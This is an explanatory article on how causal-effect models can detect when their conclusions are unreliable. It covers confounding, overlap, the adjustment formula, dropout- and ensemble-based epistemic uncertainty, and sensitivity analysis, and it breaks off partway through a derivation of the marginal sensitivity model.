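# Causal inference with uncertainty estimation: how a model can tell when its causal conclusions are unreliable

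## When is a causal conclusion unreliable?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates the effects of an action, such as how many more patients would recover if doctors prescribed a drug. Correlations alone can't settle this, because people who take a drug usually differ from people who don't. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning the treatment at random. But *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) notes that trials are often very expensive, and sometimes unethical when the treatment can do harm. Researchers therefore often use observational data, such as hospital records and surveys, where nobody assigned the treatment at random.

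Uncertainty estimation measures how far a user should trust a result, usually by putting an interval around an estimate. A forecaster can check a prediction of tomorrow's temperature the day after. Nobody can check a causal estimate this way, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. A causal analysis can therefore be precise but badly wrong, with no visible sign of the error in the data. Research that combines causal inference with uncertainty estimation tries to work out when this is likely, so that a model can widen its interval or withhold an answer.

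### Potential outcomes

Much of this research uses the potential outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is Y(1) − Y(0). A patient who would recover with a drug but not without it has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the effect is 1. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

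Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE), written τ(x), is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with the same recorded characteristics x, such as age, sex and blood pressure. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, which sets out a procedure for building treatment recommendations from hospital records, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) observe that x in such records is usually unique to each patient. This is why the literature often calls CATEs "patient-level" effects.

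A CATE is still an average, however finely x describes a person. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain x recover if they take the drug and 70% recover if they do not. The CATE is zero, but the drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may cure 30% of these patients and harm another 30%. A randomised trial of unlimited size would produce the same two figures in either case. More generally, the distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), taken separately, do not determine the distribution of their difference, as Ding (2023) explains in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference*. Xu and Mazaheri (2026), in *Estimating Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Causal Treatment Effect*, nevertheless propose to estimate the variance of the treatment effect. They report that observed data determine it under mild assumptions, even with unobserved confounders. The drug example shows that this result must depend on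 the added assumptions, so anyone who uses the variance has to be willing to defend them.

### Three assumptions

To get from recorded data to an average effect, an analyst needs three assumptions.

Consistency means that a treated person's recorded outcome is their Y(1), and an untreated person's is their Y(0). Equivalently, Y = T·Y(1) + (1 − T)·Y(0), where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people. Consistency fails if the records misstate who received the treatment, or if two hospital units perform substantially different procedures under one name. One person's treatment must also not affect other people's outcomes, which is doubtful for contagious diseases. Gutman and colleagues list that requirement separately, as the stable unit treatment value assumption, so they count four conditions, but three are enough if consistency is defined broadly to include it.

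Overlap means that every kind of person in the data had some chance of each treatment. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics x, and overlap requires 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x. Overlap tends to fail where clinical guidelines are clear, because if doctors always treat patients of a certain kind, the records don't show how such patients fare untreated. Analysts can examine overlap by estimating e(x) and comparing its distribution among treated and untreated people, but *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) notes that the assumption becomes harder to satisfy and to check as the number of characteristics grows. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics allow more than a million combinations, and most datasets will have nobody in the great majority of them.

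No hidden confounding means that, among people with the same x, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. It is also called ignorability, unconfoundedness or selection on observables. It would hold if doctors looked only at x and then tossed a coin, even a biased one, to decide who gets treated. It generally fails when some unrecorded factor influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. The assumption holds by design in a randomised trial, but in observational data it is, in Ding's words, "fundamentally untestable", because it concerns the Y(1) of untreated people and the Y(0) of treated people, which no dataset contains.

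Background knowledge can make the assumption more or less believable. Gutman and colleagues argue that people weigh a limited number of factors when making a decision, so a careful list of what the doctor knew at the time narrows the set of possible confounders, though they add that unconscious factors count too. This argument is reasonable for a single decision at a known time on a hospital ward, but much weaker for something like diet, which people choose over years for reasons that nobody records.

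### The adjustment formula

The three assumptions turn an unobservable average into one that an analyst can compute. Fix a value x and consider the mean of Y(1) among everybody with that x, treated or not. Without hidden confounding, the treated people with that x are representative of the whole group as far as Y(1) is concerned:

E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x].

By consistency, the Y(1) of a treated person is simply the recorded outcome:

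E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] = E[Y | T = 1, X = x].

Overlap guarantees that treated people with that x exist, so the right-hand side has a meaning. The same steps work for Y(0) with the untreated. Subtracting gives the CATE,

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x],

and averaging over how common each x is in the population gives the ATE:

ATE = Σₓ { E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x] } · P(X = x).

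This is the adjustment formula, which *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) also calls the "backdoor formula" or "stratification". The right-hand side involves only recorded quantities. Statisticians call the effect identifiable, meaning that the assumptions and unlimited data would together determine it uniquely.

The raw difference between treated and untreated people uses the same conditional means with different weights. It averages the treated outcomes over the characteristics of the treated, P(X = x | T = 1), and the untreated outcomes over the characteristics of the untreated, P(X = x | T = 0). If the treated are mostly young and the untreated mostly old, the raw difference largely compares young people on the drug with old people off it. Jesson's doctoral thesis, *Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale* (2023), equates the two quantities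 at one point, which is correct only in special cases, such as when treatment does not depend on x.

An analyst can apply the formula by counting if there are only a few groups, but grouping people by many characteristics leaves some groups with no treated or no untreated members, so analysts fit models instead. One common method trains one model on the treated people and another on the untreated, uses both to predict everybody's outcomes, and averages the difference between the predictions. The estimate then also depends on the models having the right form. Ding regards this sensitivity to the choice of model as the biggest problem with the approach, because a researcher can try many models and report whichever gives a favourable effect.

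### Intervals, posteriors and coverage

A confidence interval expresses how much an estimate would vary from one sample of patients to another. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers repeatedly compute 95% confidence intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals on average contain the true value. This frequency, called coverage, describes the method, not any particular interval, which either contains the true value or does not. It holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

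People who use these intervals professionally often misinterpret them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. It found misunderstandings in every group. A frequent one was that a confidence interval contains the true value with 95% probability.

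Stating the probability that an interval contains the true effect requires a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each effect size was before the data came in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior distribution, which expresses how plausible each effect size is afterwards. An interval that holds 95% of the posterior has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, given the model and the prior. Researchers can still estimate the interval's coverage by generating many datasets with a known effect and counting how often the resulting intervals contain it.

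Machine learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variation in outcomes that remains even when the model is known. Jesson illustrates the difference with a coin. Ten flips of a fair coin can give eight heads, and estimates of the chance of heads from repeated sets of ten flips have a standard deviation of about 0.16. With a hundred flips per set, the standard deviation is 0.05. More flips reduce this epistemic uncertainty, but someone who knows the coin is fair still can't predict the next flip, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. With a drug, epistemic uncertainty concerns the recovery rates, and aleatoric uncertainty concerns whether a particular patient will recover.

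### A drug that appears to work

Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug. The recovery rate is 60% among those who take it and 40% among those who do not, a difference of 0.20.

An analyst computes the interval from the variance of that difference, which is the variance of the outcome among the treated divided by their number, plus the same ratio for the untreated. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 in both groups. With 1,000 patients split evenly, the variance of the difference is 0.24/500 + 0.24/500 = 0.00096, and the standard error is its square root, 0.031. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.14 to 0.26. With 100,000 patients, the standard error is 0.0031 and the interval runs from 0.194 to 0.206, which is overwhelming evidence for the drug by the usual conventions.

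Now add a variable that nobody recorded. Half of the patients were mild cases and half were severe. Doctors gave the drug to 75% of the mild cases and to 25% of the severe ones. Of the mild cases 70% recover, and of the severe cases 30%, whatever they take. For 100,000 patients the full table looks like this:

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
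| Mild cases | 37,500 | 26,250 (70%) | 12,500 | 8,750 (70%) |
| Severe cases | 12,500 | 3,750 (30%) | 37,500 | 11,250 (30%) |
| All patients | 50,000 | 30,000 (60%) | 50,000 | 20,000 (40%) |

The drug has no effect. The adjustment formula, with severity as x, gives 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.30) = 0. The raw difference is 0.20 because three-quarters of the people who took the drug were mild cases, compared with one-quarter of those who did not.

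A study of 40 patients would typically have produced an interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.50, which includes the true value of zero. Over many such studies, about three intervals in four would include it. With 1,000 patients, only a few in a million would, and with 100,000, practically none would. More data narrowed the interval around a wrong value, so coverage fell far below the nominal 95%. The interval from 0.194 to 0.206 is excellent for the difference in recovery between people who took the drug and people who did not, but useless for the drug's effect. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* suggests calling confidence intervals "overconfidence intervals" when their background assumptions fail.

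### Statistical and causal uncertainty

Gutman and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a CATE estimate. Statistical uncertainty covers variation between finite samples, inherent noise in outcomes, and errors in the form of the model. Causal uncertainty comes from unverifiable assumptions, above all the absence of hidden confounders. A larger sample does not reduce it, but measuring a previously missed confounder may. *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes ordinary confidence intervals as reflecting unmeasured individuals and "confounding intervals" as reflecting unmeasured attributes. In the drug study, the sample of 100,000 patients is large enough that the missing attribute accounts for the whole error.

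Other authors divide uncertainty differently and use the same terms with different meanings. Jesson distinguishes statistical from structural uncertainty, uses "epistemic" as a synonym for "statistical", and counts noise in the outcome as structural, whereas Gutman and colleagues count it as statistical. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, call uncertainty from both finite samples and unobserved confounding epistemic. That is defensible, since not knowing about a confounder is a lack of knowledge, but it means readers can't tell from the word "epistemic" whether a larger sample would help.

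More data of the same kind would remove sampling uncertainty but not identification uncertainty. This difference matters in practice to somebody deciding what to do next.

### Six sources of unreliability

A causal estimate can go wrong for at least six reasons, and a larger sample drawn in the same way from the same source affects them differently.

| Source | Would more data of the same kind help? | What else could help |
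|---|---|---|
| Few data | Yes | Pooling with comparable studies |
| Poor overlap | Yes if one treatment is rare among some people; no if it never occurs | Withholding an estimate for those people; a trial that includes them |
| People unlike the training data | No | Data on those people |
| Hidden confounding | No | Measuring the confounder; a randomised trial |
| Wrong causal graph | Partly: data can rule out some graphs | Knowledge of timing and mechanism; experiments |
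| Misleading prior | Usually, if the effect is identifiable; otherwise not reliably | Comparing results under several priors |

**Too little data** can make a causal conclusion unreliable. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times more patients made the drug interval ten times narrower. Estimates for subgroups need a much larger total sample than estimates for a population. A subgroup of 1% of 100,000 patients has 1,000 members, and its interval is about as wide as the one from the small study.

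**Poor overlap.** Suppose that the hospital does record severity, but that doctors give the drug to 99% of mild cases. Among 1,000 patients, 500 of them mild, about five mild cases go untreated. An estimate of the untreated recovery rate from those five has a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points. With 100,000 patients, about 500 mild cases go untreated and the margin falls to about four points. If a guideline sends every mild case to treatment, there are no untreated mild cases at any sample size, and a model can only extrapolate their recovery rate. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) classes overlap violations as a source of epistemic uncertainty alongside finite data, and Jesson likewise ties overlap to statistical uncertainty. That label fits when a treatment option is rare in some group, but it can mislead when the option is absent, because more records from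 that hospital will not include any examples of it.

An analyst who suspects unmeasured confounding cannot verify from the observed data that overlap holds once the unmeasured factors are taken into account, according to *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025). Treated and untreated people may be well mixed across the recorded characteristics even though, within each group defined by the missing variable, almost everyone received the same treatment.

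A causal conclusion is also unreliable when it concerns a kind of person who does not appear in the training data. This differs from poor overlap, where the data include that kind of person but with only one of the treatments. A model trained only on adults' records has no basis for an estimate about children, and adding more adults would not provide one. The uncertainty interval should widen as a person's characteristics move further from those in the data, but many flexible models return a confident estimate for any input unless they are designed to widen the interval.

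**Hidden confounding**, as in the drug example, causes bias. An analyst cannot determine an upper limit on this bias from the data, and it can be arbitrarily large when the outcome is unbounded. But the analyst can assume a limit, usually written Λ, on how strongly a hidden factor may shift the odds of treatment, and then compute how much the conclusion could change.

A causal conclusion can be unreliable because the causal graph behind it is wrong. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. An analyst needs one, at least implicitly, to choose the characteristics x in the adjustment formula, and adding more characteristics is not always safer. Gutman and colleagues recommend adjusting for confounders, or measured stand-ins for them, but not for mediators, which lie on the path from treatment to outcome. They also advise against adjusting for instruments,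 which influence the treatment and affect the outcome only through it, because doing so can increase both bias and variance.

The same counts in the table of 100,000 patients can support different causal conclusions, depending on what the rows mean. Suppose "mild" now stands for patients whose fever had gone by the third day of treatment, "severe" stands for patients whose fever had not, and chance decided who took the drug. The fever then clears in 75% of patients with the drug and 25% without it, and patients whose fever clears recover more often. The raw difference of 0.20 is the drug's true effect. Adjusting for fever wrongly gives zero, because it removes the route by which the drug helps. The counts are identical in the two stories, so no number of further patients could tell them apart. We can tell them apart because we know that severity came before the treatment and the fall in fever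 came after it. Other pairs of graphs do imply different patterns in the data, and a larger sample is useful for distinguishing those.

**A misleading prior.** Suppose the true recovery rate on the drug is 60%, but an analyst's prior carries the same weight as data from 100 earlier patients, 90 of whom recovered. If 300 of 500 treated patients recover, the posterior mean is 390/600, or 65%, which is five points too high. If 30,000 of 50,000 recover, it is 60.1%, and the prior hardly matters. No amount of data can correct a prior that gives zero probability to the truth, but most other priors lose their influence as data accumulate, if the data bear directly on the quantity being estimated.

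Priors about hidden confounding are different because their influence can persist however much data is collected. Suppose an analyst has no severity records and considers two explanations of the drug data. In the first, the drug raises recovery from 40% to 60%. In the second, the drug does nothing and severity produces the whole difference in the way described above. Both explanations predict exactly the same frequencies of treatment and recovery, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. An analyst who starts with 90% on the working drug still has 90% on it after a million patients, and a posterior mean effect of about 0.18. A colleague who starts with 10% ends with a mean effect of about 0.02. Both have used Bayes' rule correctly, and their disagreement comes entirely from the prior. A reader who sees only one of the two posteriors has no way to notice how much it depends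 on the prior.

These sources also occur together. According to *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data*, research still lacks an interval whose width responds to finite data, failures of overlap and hidden confounding at once. The paper adds that forecasts over several time steps introduce another source, since each prediction error feeds into the next step. The clinical framework of Gutman and colleagues handles the combination with two settings, the statistical confidence level and the assumed amount of hidden confounding, which together give a lower and an upper bound on τ(x). If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system may defer to the doctor. Somebody has to choose the assumed amount of confounding, and the bounds are only as believable as that assumption.

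Researchers can't observe the true effect in real records, so they often test such methods on semi-synthetic benchmarks. These combine real people's recorded characteristics with simulated outcomes, so every true effect is known. Gutman and colleagues advise giving the simulated outcomes the same scale as the real ones and a similar variance, and they use the simulation mainly to find out whether a dataset is large enough for the task. Outcomes simulated from the recorded characteristics alone contain no hidden confounding, so testing how a method handles it means adding some deliberately, as Jesson does in a benchmark with one hidden confounder.

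## Can a model notice when it has no comparable cases?

A model lacks comparable cases when a patient is unlike anyone in its training data, or when similar patients all received the same treatment. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to detect both gaps with one measure. If doctors almost never treat patients with certain characteristics, then by Bayes' rule such patients are almost absent from the treated group. A model that predicts outcomes under treatment has to extrapolate for them, as it would for someone unlike anyone in the training data.

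### Disagreement between plausible networks

Many different networks can fit the same data about equally well. They have to make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but they can disagree where there is little. Jesson and colleagues use the networks' disagreement about a patient's treatment effect to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The procedure starts with a prior over the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each draw from the resulting posterior would be one plausible network. Computing the exact posterior is impractical for large networks, so the procedure approximates it with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, usually to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at prediction time, so each random pattern gives a slightly different network. Yarin Gal,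 a co-author of the 2020 paper, and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that these networks are approximately draws from a posterior. The 2020 experiments used 100 patterns.

Each network j predicts the patient's expected outcome with the treatment, μ₁ʲ(x), and without it, μ₀ʲ(x). The difference, τⱼ(x) = μ₁ʲ(x) − μ₀ʲ(x), is that network's estimate of the CATE. The mean of these differences over M networks serves as the overall estimate, and their variance is the epistemic uncertainty:

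Var[τ(x)] ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ τⱼ(x)² − ((1/M) Σⱼ τⱼ(x))².

Suppose doctors have often given a drug to patients like A but never to patients like B, and four networks predict these recovery probabilities:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with the drug | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A without it | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Effect for A | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
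| B with the drug | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B without it | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Effect for B | 0.49 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The mean effect is 0.20 for both patients, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.007 for A and 0.21 for B. A system that withholds its recommendation when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold between these two values would advise A and refer B to a doctor. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong recommendation is compared with a withheld one.

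This variance concerns only the CATE, not how much the effect varies between people with the same x. The law of total variance separates the two, with ω standing for the network's weights:

Var[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] = E[Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | x, ω)] + Var[μ₁(x; ω) − μ₀(x; ω)].

Jesson and colleagues keep only the last term. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect with Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings and U-Statistic Regression* (2021) notes that variation between people can matter even where overlap holds. Two groups may both have a CATE of 4, but that effect may be large compared with the variation between individuals in one group and small compared with it in the other.

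The variance also doesn't reflect hidden confounding. In the earlier example of 100,000 patients without severity records, the networks would all estimate an effect near 0.20, although the drug did nothing. According to Jesson's thesis, the 2020 measure accounts only for insufficient similarity and overlap.

### Why the propensity score is a poor substitute

Analysts usually deal with poor overlap by trimming, which means estimating the propensity score e(x) and dropping people whose score is close to 0 or 1. Trimming generally changes the population that an average effect describes, and if the goal is to advise individuals, the people dropped get no advice.

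The trouble with using the score for this purpose is that it is a proportion, and a proportion contains no information about the number of people behind it. Take n people with the same x and the recovery rates from the earlier drug example, 60% with the drug and 40% without it. The variance of the estimated effect is then roughly

0.24 / (n · e(x)) + 0.24 / (n · (1 − e(x))).

If there are 100,000 such people and their score is 0.02, about 2,000 took the drug and 98,000 did not. The standard error of the effect is 0.011, which is small enough for most purposes. If there are four people and their score is 0.5, two took the drug and two did not, and the standard error is 0.49. A rule that drops everyone with a score below 0.05 or above 0.95 would discard the first estimate and keep the second, even though the first is far more precise.

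The propensity score is even less informative about a kind of person who is missing from the data altogether. The model will still return a number for that person, and if the number is 0.5, trimming will treat the case as ideal.

### Overlap with many characteristics

Trimming also discards more data as the number of recorded characteristics grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a tension between two of the assumptions behind the adjustment formula. Recording more characteristics usually makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap.

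This can happen quickly. Suppose half of a population receives a treatment, and each of many independent yes-or-no characteristics is present in 55% of treated people and 45% of untreated people. Knowing one characteristic moves the propensity score only from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45. With 100 characteristics, a typical treated person has 55 and lacks 45, so the odds of treatment are (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a score of 0.88. With 400, the typical treated person's score is about 0.9997, so the characteristics together almost determine who gets treated, even though each differs only slightly between the groups.

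D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved a general version of this. They study strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators of the ATE need this condition for their guarantees, because the variance they can achieve contains e(x) and 1 − e(x) in denominators. If half the population receives the treatment, and the p characteristics are uncorrelated within each group and have a standard deviation of 1, strict overlap implies

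average difference in means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

For η = 0.1 the numerator is 2.67, so the treated and untreated groups can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average with 100 characteristics, and by at most 0.08 with 1,000. A study with many characteristics therefore has strict overlap only if its two groups are almost as similar, on average, as those in a randomised trial. The limit is looser if the characteristics are highly correlated, since a thousand near-copies of one measurement contain little more information than the original.

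Two other results are easier to use in practice. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict who received the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η, so a classifier that reaches 98% on new patients rules out any η above 0.02. Accuracy also limits how many patients can remain after trimming, because the share with scores between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy)/η. With 98% accuracy, an analyst who keeps only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 retains at most 0.02/0.1, or 20%, of the patients.

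An analyst could set a weaker requirement, that each person's missing outcome lie within the range of the other group's data, so that a model interpolates rather than extrapolates. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that this is also difficult to achieve with a moderate number of characteristics. For treatments that change over time, *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* observes that overlap becomes harder to achieve as the treatment sequence gets longer.

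D'Amour and colleagues describe ways to handle a lack of overlap, each of which needs a further assumption. If the treatment depends on only a few characteristics, overlap in those is enough. If the effect is the same for everybody, an analyst can estimate it where overlap holds and apply it elsewhere. An analyst can also remove characteristics that predict the treatment but are not needed to control confounding. These assumptions can be reasonable, but an analyst can't reliably tell from the data when they are wrong. A measure of epistemic uncertainty can at best identify the people for whom a model relies on such assumptions, and it can't restore overlap.

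### The 2020 experiments

Jesson and colleagues compared withholding by epistemic variance with propensity trimming and with random withholding. They built one dataset, CEMNIST, to expose the weakness of the propensity score. Its images of handwritten digits stand in for patients with complicated records. Half of the training images, about 6,000, show the digit nine, and about 670 of these are treated. Roughly 670 images show the digit two, and all of them are treated. Each remaining digit has about 330 treated and 330 untreated images.

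A good rule should withhold the twos first and the nines last. Propensity trimming withholds the twos, but it also starts to withhold nines because their propensity scores are low. Yet the model has more data on the effect for nines than for any other digit. With half of the cases withheld, the root-mean-square error of the CATE in one of the models was about 0.29 under random withholding, 0.23 under propensity trimming and 0.04 under epistemic variance. The true effects are all 1 or −1. The design was favourable because nines make up exactly half of the images, so a rule that withholds half can keep only the nines. The task was also easy, since random withholding left only about 1% of recommendations wrong.

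The other tests used semi-synthetic benchmarks. IHDP takes 25 characteristics of 747 children from a randomised trial of home visits by specialists and simulates their later test scores. Its designers removed children of non-white mothers from the treated group, so overlap fails for those children. Jesson and colleagues also made a harder version by removing all unmarried mothers, about half of the total, from the training data but not the test data. They also hid marital status from the models, so that a model could identify the unfamiliar families only through other characteristics. The third benchmark, ACIC 2016, has 4,802 cases with 58 characteristics and simulates both treatments and outcomes.

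The table gives the error on the remaining cases for two of the six models. TARNet is a neural network with a separate branch for each treatment, used here with Monte Carlo dropout. BART is an older Bayesian method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Benchmark and nominal share withheld | Model | Random | Propensity trimming | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, 10% | TARNet | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
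| IHDP, 10% | BART | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| IHDP without unmarried mothers, 50% | TARNet | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| IHDP without unmarried mothers, 50% | BART | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ACIC 2016, 10% | TARNet | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACIC 2016, 10% | BART | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Epistemic variance gave the lowest error for all six models on all three benchmarks. Propensity trimming never beat random withholding by more than 0.2. This is expected in the version without unmarried mothers, because the propensity score measures how treatments were divided among people like those in the training data, not whether a new person resembles them.

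That version of the comparison sets its thresholds on the training data, so a rule that responds to unfamiliar people may withhold more than the nominal 50% of the test cases, which would bias the comparison in its favor. The results also don't show that the method needs a neural network. BART had the lowest error of any model on ACIC 2016, and Jennifer Hill and Yu-Sung Su had already used its uncertainty in 2013 to discard cases without overlap when estimating average effects. The 2020 paper extended the idea to individual recommendations and to networks that can take images or long medical records as input.

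### Confidence far from the training data

The method depends on networks disagreeing where data are missing, and the main objection is that they may agree there and all be wrong. This problem comes from the approximate posterior, not the variance formula, and critics of Monte Carlo dropout raised it soon after the 2020 paper. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) argued that the distribution dropout produces fits the intended Bayesian model poorly and is "essentially non-Bayesian".

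Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout gives wider intervals where training data are missing. They trained models on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of its range. They compared dropout with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they sampled by a slower and more accurate method, and with a Gaussian process, which defines a distribution over functions directly. Both comparison models gave wider intervals inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout intervals kept roughly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the training data, dropout variance stayed constant across the hole, even though the prediction errors there were large.

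If that happened in a causal model, patient B would look as safe as patient A. The experiments used small networks and artificial curves with no treatment in them, and the authors say dropout needs more tests before anyone rejects it fully. But a failure on such a simple problem is a reason to distrust dropout on harder ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) provides some further evidence from medical images. It compared ways to decide which predictions to withhold when grading diabetic eye disease. With dropout, total uncertainty, which includes noise in the outcome, worked better than every purely epistemic measure. The ranking was different with a Bayesian neural network.

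Causal studies have also found dropout intervals too narrow. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) reports that, for treatments given over time, the intervals from an existing dropout-based method often contained a smaller share of outcomes than their stated level. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) found the same for treatments that vary in amount, such as drug doses, on simulated data with a single confounder. The 2020 method can still work when intervals are too narrow. If every standard deviation were half as large as it should be, coverage would be poor, but the order of the patients would not change and the system would withhold the same recommendations. Variance that stays flat where data are missing is a bigger problem because it makes the order wrong.

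A common alternative is the deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes training several networks with the same architecture on the same data, but with different random seeds. Djupskås and colleagues found that combining dropout networks from different seeds produced wider intervals in the gap, much closer to those of the Bayesian models, but required more computing. In tests on models of turbulent flow, *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that an exact Gaussian process represented uncertainty outside the training region best, followed by an ensemble, but the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the data. In medicine, a patient at that border might be slightly older than anyone in the records, and such a patient is more likely to visit a clinic than someone wholly unlike the recorded patients.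 The study of continuous treatments found ensemble coverage especially poor.

Gaussian processes avoid much of this because their uncertainty usually grows with distance from the data, but distance between raw images or long records means little. One solution is to have a neural network convert each input into a shorter list of features and apply the Gaussian process to those. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) showed that this can fail because training rewards the network for squeezing features together. The network can then give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as familiar ones, a problem they call feature collapse, and the Gaussian process returns a confident prediction. In one test, such a model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating photographs of a familiar kind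 from images of house numbers.

The DUE method constrains the network so that its features roughly preserve the distances between inputs. On the IHDP tests from 2020, withholding the most uncertain 10% of cases left DUE with an error of 0.48, compared with 0.76 for both the dropout TARNet and an ensemble of five TARNets. In the version without unmarried mothers, with 50% withheld, the errors were 1.05 for DUE and about 1.2 for the other two. Much of DUE's lead in that harder version came from better predictions overall rather than from better identification of unreliable cases. Withholding the most uncertain cases instead of random ones cut DUE's error by 36%, from 1.63, and the dropout TARNet's by 45%, from 2.2.

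Dropout variance was therefore informative on this benchmark, although it failed on simple curves. The reason isn't clear from the error figures, which don't show whether the withheld cases were mainly the unmarried mothers or just families whose outcomes were hard to predict. Later work has continued to use Gaussian processes on learned features. For example, *To Predict or to Reject* (2023) uses their variance to decide when to withhold effect estimates for people connected in a network.

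None of these methods is guaranteed to work. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUE's uncertainty could be wrong because parts of its network do not preserve distances. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that variance in predictions misses some uncertainty about a network's weights, because many settings of the weights are equivalent. That matters less for treatment decisions, since equivalent settings lead to the same recommendation. In particle physics, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) warns that ensembles do not capture all epistemic uncertainty and that researchers typically need separate cross-checks. For a treatment model, one such check is to remove a known group from the training data, as Jesson and colleagues did with unmarried mothers, and see whether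 the variance rises specifically for that group.

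## How far could an unmeasured cause change the answer?

Networks trained on the same records are affected by the same hidden confounding, so disagreement between them can't reveal it. An analyst can instead use sensitivity analysis, raising the assumed limit on hidden confounding until the conclusion no longer holds.

### A limit on the odds of treatment

A common way to set the limit is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let u stand for whatever is missing from the records, so that x and u together would remove all confounding, and let e(x, u) be the probability of treatment for someone with characteristics x and hidden factor u. The odds of treatment are the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. The model assumes that knowing u would change these odds by at most a factor Λ:

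1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If patients with a certain x have a 50% chance of treatment, Λ = 2 allows the chance for those with a particular u to be anywhere from 33% to 67%. The analyst doesn't have to specify what u is, how many factors it contains or how it affects treatment.

To turn this limit into a range of effects, split the mean of Y(1) into a part that the records determine and a part that they don't:

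E[Y(1) | x] = e(x) · E[Y | T = 1, x] + (1 − e(x)) · E[Y(1) | T = 0, x].

The only unknown is the last term, the average outcome that untreated people would have had with the treatment. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of any value of u among the untreated is between 1/Λ and Λ times its frequency among the treated. People with the same x and u have the same distribution of Y(1) whether or not they took the treatment. The missing outcomes therefore have the same distribution as the treated people's recorded outcomes after reweighting, with weights that lie between 1/Λ and Λ and average 1.

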